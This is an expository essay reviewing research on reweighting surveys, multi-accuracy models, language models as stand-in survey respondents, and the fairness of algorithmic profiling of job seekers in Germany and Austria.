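Propensity weighting begins by pooling the available data, called the source, with data on the characteristics of the target population. A statistical model estimates e(x), the probability that a person with characteristics x comes from the target data. Each person in the source then gets the weight

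w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x))

and the estimate for the target is the weighted average of their answers. People who are common in the target and rare in the source count for more.

Suppose 80% of a survey's respondents are graduates. If 70% of the graduates and 50% of the others are vaccinated, the survey's average is 66%. Weighting the responses to match a town where 30% are graduates gives 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 50% = 56%. For a town where half are graduates, weighting gives 60%, but the researcher has to calculate new weights.

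The alternative is to build one prediction model from the source and average its predictions over the people in each town. An ordinary model may not be good enough. One that predicts 66% for everybody is right on average in the survey, yet it is 4 points too low for graduates and 16 too high for the rest. Kim and colleagues therefore require the model to be right on average for many overlapping groups at once, a property called multi-accuracy:

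| average over the source of c(x) × (y − p(x)) | ≤ α

Here y is the true outcome, p(x) is the prediction and α is a small tolerance. The function c picks out a group, for instance by equaling 1 for graduates and 0 for others, and the condition must hold for every c in a large collection. An algorithm searches for a c that violates the condition, adjusts the predictions and repeats until it finds none. Multicalibration is stricter because it applies the same check at each level of prediction. For example, among graduates whose predicted chance of being vaccinated is 30%, about 30% should be vaccinated.

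The functions in the collection need not be simple groups, and this is what lets one model serve many populations. Suppose the collection includes the propensity weights for some town, scaled to average 1. Then

average prediction in the town
= average of w(x) × p(x) in the source
≈ average of w(x) × y in the source
= true average in the town.

The first step only rewrites the town as a reweighted version of the source. The second is multi-accuracy, with w in place of c. The third assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcome in both places. The researcher doesn't have to calculate the town's weights, as long as they belong to the collection the algorithm searched or are close to something in it. The researcher still needs the characteristics of the town's residents, but not their outcomes.

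In the paper's tests, which included estimating mortality across two American health surveys, the single model was competitive with weights made for each target. The model is most useful when many people will reuse the same data, or when the source data are too sensitive to share but the model is not. For one survey with one known target, ordinary weighting is simpler, and there is little reason to replace it.

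Both methods rely on that third step. If vaccinated graduates are more willing to answer than unvaccinated ones, the survey may find that 70% of graduates are vaccinated when the true figure is 60%, and both methods will apply the 70% in every town. The Household Pulse survey probably had a similar problem, since its estimate was far too high even after weighting for education and race. Adding more groups does not help if the characteristic that matters is missing from the data, and weighting cannot correct false answers.

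### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

If a group is missing altogether, a researcher might give a language model a description of a person from that group, such as a 45-year-old woman from Saxony with a vocational qualification, and have it predict that person's answers. MCML's *Research Group Frauke Kreuter* has published several tests of this idea on political opinion.

Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz published *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* in 2026, without Kreuter. They described each respondent of the 2017 German election study to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and asked how that person had voted. The model overstated support for the Greens and the Left. It predicted the votes of typical voters, such as people who identified with a party, reasonably well, but missed much of what influenced other voters' choices. The election result had been public for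 years when OpenAI trained the model, which should have made the task easier.

In *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2025), Bolei Ma, Kreuter and others studied answers in people's own words instead of vote choice. They gave several models demographic descriptions and compared the generated answers with those of real Germans. Llama, Meta's model, came closest. It did best for groups whose members largely agreed, and better for supporters of the Greens and the Left than for those of the far-right AfD. Leaving a characteristic out of the description could change the results considerably. The models would be hard to use for filling gaps in a survey, because they did worst where opinions within a group varied and real respondents would have been most informative.

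Both studies relied on the answers the models gave. In *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), Sarah Ball, Simeon Allmendinger, Niklas Kühl and Kreuter instead searched the models' internal activity for components associated with political parties and used these to forecast votes. The forecasts were sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers, but the benefit varied between countries, parties and models. A researcher would need real election or survey results to know when to trust these forecasts.

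Other groups now combine models with human respondents instead of using models to replace them. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested four ways of generating answers to one question about diet and two about opinions. Averaged over the three questions, the estimates missed the true value by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A crude baseline, which used random answers for the opinion questions and an earlier day's food intake for the diet question, missed by 24%.

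The researchers then used 100 human answers to correct the estimates:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for everyone) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) among the 100

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model's predictions affect the estimate. If λ = 1 and the model predicts that 70% of the population and 68% of the 100 people interviewed would say yes, but only 60% of those interviewed do, then the model was 8 points too high for the interviewed group. The estimate for the population becomes 70 − 8 = 62%. A model that is badly wrong about the overall level can still help, as long as it captures some of the differences between people.

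With λ chosen for each case, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%. Almost all of the improvement came from the human answers. Averaged over the questions, adding the models made 100 interviews about as precise as 101 to 107 interviews without them. With λ fixed at 1, the models added so much noise that 100 interviews were only as precise as 57 to 68.

These were small models by current standards, and better ones might add more. The possible gain depends on how well a model predicts individual answers. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an approximate rule for n interviews:

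effective number of interviews = n / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.10 makes a survey worth 11% more interviews, and doubling its worth would take an R² of 0.50. Across 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7–12% for conventional statistical models trained on survey data. Language models added less. A gain of 10% is useful when interviews are expensive, but it falls well short of what people who speak of synthetic respondents have in mind.

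The correction also measures the model's error only among people who answered. In the earlier nonresponse example, 70% of respondents said yes, but the true figure for the population was 62%. Suppose a model predicted 62% for both groups. The correction would treat the model's predictions as 8 points too low and raise a correct population estimate to 70%. Wei and Zhu accordingly present the method as a way to make a good sample more precise, not to make a poor one representative. Researchers who save money on interviews this way would do well to spend it on reaching people who seldom answer, as Ipsos did with its tablets.

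## Fairness and responsible data use in public services

Public employment services in many countries estimate how likely each new job seeker is to become long-term unemployed, which in Germany means staying unemployed for more than a year. They use the estimate to decide who gets support, such as training or a hiring subsidy, so a wrong prediction can keep someone out of a training course. In Germany, caseworkers do this profiling. Kreuter and three co-authors examined what might happen if a statistical model did it instead (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024, *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*).

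They used a 2% sample of administrative records that cover about 80% of the German labour force but exclude civil servants and the self-employed. The sample contained 303,724 people who became unemployed between 2010 and 2016. Of their 643,690 unemployment spells, 15.2% lasted more than a year. The researchers built 157 predictors from people's histories, such as age, schooling, last wage and time on benefits.

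They then trained four types of model. Two were forms of logistic regression, one plain and one with a penalty that shrinks the influence of unhelpful predictors. The others were random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They tested the models on spells from 2015 and 2016, which were not in the training data.

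A risk score alone does not determine who gets help, so the researchers compared three policies. Two supported the people at highest risk, either the top 10% or the top 25%. The third supported the middle 50% and was modeled on a plan in Austria.

### Whom would a model select?

An earlier version of the study, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), gives enough detail to work out the consequences for 2016. That year had 89,710 spells, of which 11,508 became long-term. The most accurate model, gradient boosting, would have done the following:

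| Policy | Long-term cases found | Long-term cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | about 3,355 | about 8,150 | about 5,616 |
| Top 25% | about 6,640 | about 4,870 | about 15,790 |

Picking 10% of the spells at random would have found about 1,150 long-term cases. The model found nearly three times as many but still missed seven in ten. The labels also contain some measurement error, because a spell can end when someone stops reporting to the employment service, and the records then count that person as a success even if they never found work.

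To compare groups, the researchers used several measures, including these two:

statistical parity difference = share of non-Germans selected − share of Germans selected

false negative rate difference = share of non-German long-term cases missed − share of German long-term cases missed

The first does not account for who needed help, and the second includes only people who became long-term unemployed. "Non-German" refers to citizenship, and the shares are of unemployment spells, not people.

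The next table gives the parity differences for gradient boosting in 2016. The other columns show what these differences would mean if one spell in six belonged to a non-German.

| | Germans | Non-Germans | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became long-term unemployed | 13% | 11% | −0.02 |
| Selected, top 10% | 11% | 5% | −0.06 |
| Selected, top 25% | 27% | 15% | −0.12 |
| Selected, middle 50% | 46% | 69% | +0.23 |

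The model exaggerated a small real difference. The top quarter, middle half and bottom quarter cover everyone, so the three parity differences must add up to zero. Non-Germans were therefore also about 11 percentage points less likely to be in the lowest-risk quarter, and their scores clustered in the middle. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that German records contain little about jobs held abroad. A model with less information about someone tends to predict a value close to the average.

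Kern and colleagues note that the 10% policy came closest to the true differences between groups. But it looks worse in relative terms because, on the table's assumption, non-Germans had less than half the Germans' chance of selection, compared with slightly more than half under the 25% policy. The 25% policy had a bigger gap in percentage points but selected about three times as many non-Germans.

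The journal version also reports that, under both high-risk policies, the models missed a larger share of the non-Germans who became long-term unemployed than of the Germans who did. The gap was especially large for non-German men. It reversed under the medium-risk policy, but that policy is not plainly better for non-Germans, because it deliberately passes over the people at highest risk. The researchers also warn that some programmes do not help and that compulsory ones can be a burden.

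Leaving gender and nationality out of the predictors did not prevent these gaps, because other predictors are correlated with them. Training only on the most recent year, in the hope that newer records contained less discrimination, did not help much either. Comparing only people with a high school diploma narrowed the parity difference from −0.12 to −0.07 under the 25% policy, so education explains part of the difference.

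A model can select groups at equal rates and still predict poorly. Under the 25% policy, plain logistic regression selected Germans and non-Germans at almost the same rate (a difference of +0.01). It was also the least accurate of the four models overall, and its accuracy dropped most in the smaller groups.

Another measure, consistency, is higher when people with similar histories get the same result. For gradient boosting, it fell from 0.93 under the 10% policy to 0.77 under the medium-risk policy, which the researchers concluded treated individuals less fairly. Much of the fall comes from the change in the share of people selected. A lottery would score about 0.82 when selecting 10% of people and 0.50 when selecting half, because two people are more likely to get the same result when nearly everyone is turned down.

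### Accurate predictions and just decisions

Kreuter and her co-authors do not recommend any of the three policies. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022), they argue that researchers often conflate fairness and justice. They define fairness as a property of the prediction and justice as a property of the rule that turns predictions into decisions. Their criterion for a fair prediction, error fairness, requires that its errors not be systematically related to people's characteristics, including those the data don't record. This is more demanding than checking a few groups and is similar in aim to multi-accuracy.

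They describe four principles for making the decision. Suppose a service has one training place and three applicants. Without training, their risks of long-term unemployment are 80%, 40% and 10%. Training would lower these by 5, 20 and 2 percentage points. Need favours the first applicant, who is worst off. Efficiency favours the second, whom the training helps most. Equality of treatment calls for a lottery, and desert might favour whoever has contributed most to the insurance fund. A perfect prediction of risk would identify only the applicant in greatest need. To apply the efficiency principle, the service would have to know how much training would lower each person's risk, which an ordinary risk model does not estimate.

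German law requires the employment service to improve women's chances in the labour market. On the view that prediction and decision should be kept separate, developers should make the predictions as accurate as possible for everyone, and the service should then favour women openly in its allocation rule. Altering the risk scores to get the same result would hide the choice to favour women. Like Kreuter's group, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) separate the two steps in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*.

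Kuppler and colleagues say that fairness and justice never conflict, so an agency can have both. That seems too simple, because somebody has to choose what to predict before either step begins. The choice matters in refugee allocation, where algorithms recommend the place where each person is likely to do best. In *Location matching on shaky grounds*, Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) studied GeoMatch, a tool for improving economic integration. They found that the gains differed substantially when they made social integration the goal.

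Decisions based on predictions can also change the conditions those predictions rely on. In *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration?*, Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2025), including Kreuter, simulated several ways of distributing refugees across Germany. Algorithmic assignment could improve both economic and social integration overall, but the gains varied between places and groups and might reinforce existing inequalities. Each round of allocation also changed the make-up of local communities, so a prediction that is accurate for the first arrivals in a town may be wrong for later ones. Leaving out this feedback would have made the results misleading.

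These results depend on how the simulated refugees behave. *A Simulation Framework for Studying the Social Impacts of Algorithm-Based Refugee Matching* (Kern, Kappenberger and colleagues, 2025), a related paper without Kreuter, bases that behaviour on a survey of asylum seekers and refugees in Germany. This makes the simulation more realistic, but it can only identify possible side effects, not forecast their size.

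### Better predictions or more places?

An agency with money to spend could improve its model or support more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, a paper without Kreuter, compare the two with a simple ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from selecting more people / gain from predicting better

Extra capacity and better prediction can each increase the share of the worst-off whom the system finds. If extra capacity increases that share by twice as much as better prediction does, it is the better buy unless it costs more than twice as much.

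They tested this on German records, with a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Selecting 10% of job seekers found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and selecting 25% found 56%. Finding three-quarters would require selecting about 40%. For a model of this quality, raising capacity by 10 percentage points generally did more good than explaining another 10% of the variation, but the advantage shrank as capacity grew. In their mathematical model, better prediction matters most when a system explains almost nothing or is already nearly perfect.

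In the 2021 figures, gradient boosting found about 410 more cases of long-term unemployment than plain logistic regression at the 10% threshold. An agency using logistic regression could have found as many by selecting roughly 12% of job seekers instead of 10%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also trained a small decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper, and it found only 1–8% fewer of the worst-off than their complex model.

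The calculation assumes that a false alarm does no harm. This is reasonable when the agency offers a voluntary interview, but less so when it requires a course. The ratio also counts every long-term case equally and cannot show whether a system misses one group more than another. Better data on non-German job seekers might be worth buying even if they raised average accuracy only slightly.

### The Austrian dispute

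Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) announced in 2018 that it would sort job seekers into three groups. Group A had more than a 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months. Group C had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else was in group B, which would get most of the expensive support. The AMS said this support did little for the other two groups.

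Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, studied the system's technical and policy documents and argued that it was political from the start, because officials had chosen the time periods, the thresholds and the goal of efficiency under pressure to save money. Nearly all the variables described the job seeker. The AMS could legally collect data on employers' hiring behaviour but did not use them, so discrimination by employers appeared in the model as a weakness of the applicant. People in group C might then get less help and stay unemployed, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

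Public anger centred on a deduction of 0.14 for being female. On the model's logistic scale, this would lower a 67% chance to about 64%. The published example concerned short-term prospects, so the deduction alone could only move a woman from group A to group B, where support was greater. A separate long-term model determined who went into group C. The greater danger was that several disadvantages, such as age, poor health and a broken work history, would together push someone below 25%.

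The AMS replied that its model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It said it had set the thresholds so that uncertain cases would tend to fall into group B and keep their support, and that people under 25 would get full support whatever their group. It also said that caseworkers would make the final decision, treating the algorithm as a second opinion, and that caseworkers' own assessments had been more pessimistic than the software's.

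This reply is partly persuasive. A model that ignored discrimination would underestimate how much help some people need, and a service could use predictions that reflect it to direct more support to those at highest risk. Australia, Ireland and Sweden use profiling in roughly this way. But an accurate description of the labour market does not justify giving less to the people it disadvantages most. The case for concentrating on group B depends on evidence that the programmes work better for that group, and on a decision to put efficiency before need.

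Leaving the decision to a human is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Allhutter and colleagues point out that caseworkers had little time and were supposed to give reasons whenever they overruled the system. In Poland, staff using a similar tool hardly ever changed its classifications.

### Do fairness results carry over?

Evidence from one country may not apply in another. The German models too often failed to flag non-Germans at high risk. According to Kern and colleagues, Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven found that the Flemish employment service's model too often labelled migrants as high-risk when they were not. Being overlooked harms migrants more if the label brings welcome help, while being wrongly labelled harms them more if it brings stigma or obligations.

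Much research on fairness relies on a few datasets, above all Adult (American census data), COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida) and German Credit. All three have known faults, such as coding mistakes or contrived prediction tasks. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues, including Kreuter and Kern, assembled a larger collection, FairGround. Its 44 datasets yield 136 test scenarios when combined with different sensitive attributes, such as sex or age. The researchers ran seven methods for reducing unfairness and an uncorrected logistic regression five times each on every scenario, producing 5,440 models.

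No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably across scenarios. Many corrections changed the scores by no more than 0.01, and larger gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy. A method's performance depended partly on how easily the other variables could predict the sensitive attribute. This is also a concern in the job-seeker data, where the gaps appeared even though the models had no direct information about nationality.

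The experiment is good evidence that a method's success on two or three popular datasets does little to predict how it will perform on others. An employment service could not use the results to choose a method. Simson and colleagues reduced the sensitive attributes to two categories and used standard settings, and they describe the results as illustrative. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. An agency would still have to test a method on its own records, as researchers did in the German study.

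### What does the public accept?

Profiling usually relies on data that people gave for some other purpose. The German records help to calculate pensions, and the AMS reused information it already held on its clients. In *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit* (2021), Frederic Gerdon, Kreuter and others studied when people accept such uses. They asked people in Germany, in 2019 and again in spring 2020, to judge short descriptions of data sharing that varied the recipient and whether the purpose was to benefit the individual or the public. After the pandemic began, people were more willing to accept a public authority's use of health data for public benefit, so people's consent to one use is weak evidence that they would consent to a different use, or to the same use at another time.

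Kern, Gerdon, Kreuter and two colleagues used the same kind of experiment in *Humans versus Machines* (*Patterns*, 2022) to study how fair people consider decisions made by humans and algorithms. They varied the setting and how much of the decision an algorithm made. People considered a human decision that followed an automated recommendation about as fair as a decision made mainly by a human, and fairer than one made by an algorithm alone.

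The AMS said it would use this arrangement. But people who approve of it presumably imagine a caseworker who reads the file and sometimes disagrees with the algorithm. An agency that cites such surveys in its defence should publish how often its staff overrule the algorithm and how much time they have to do so.
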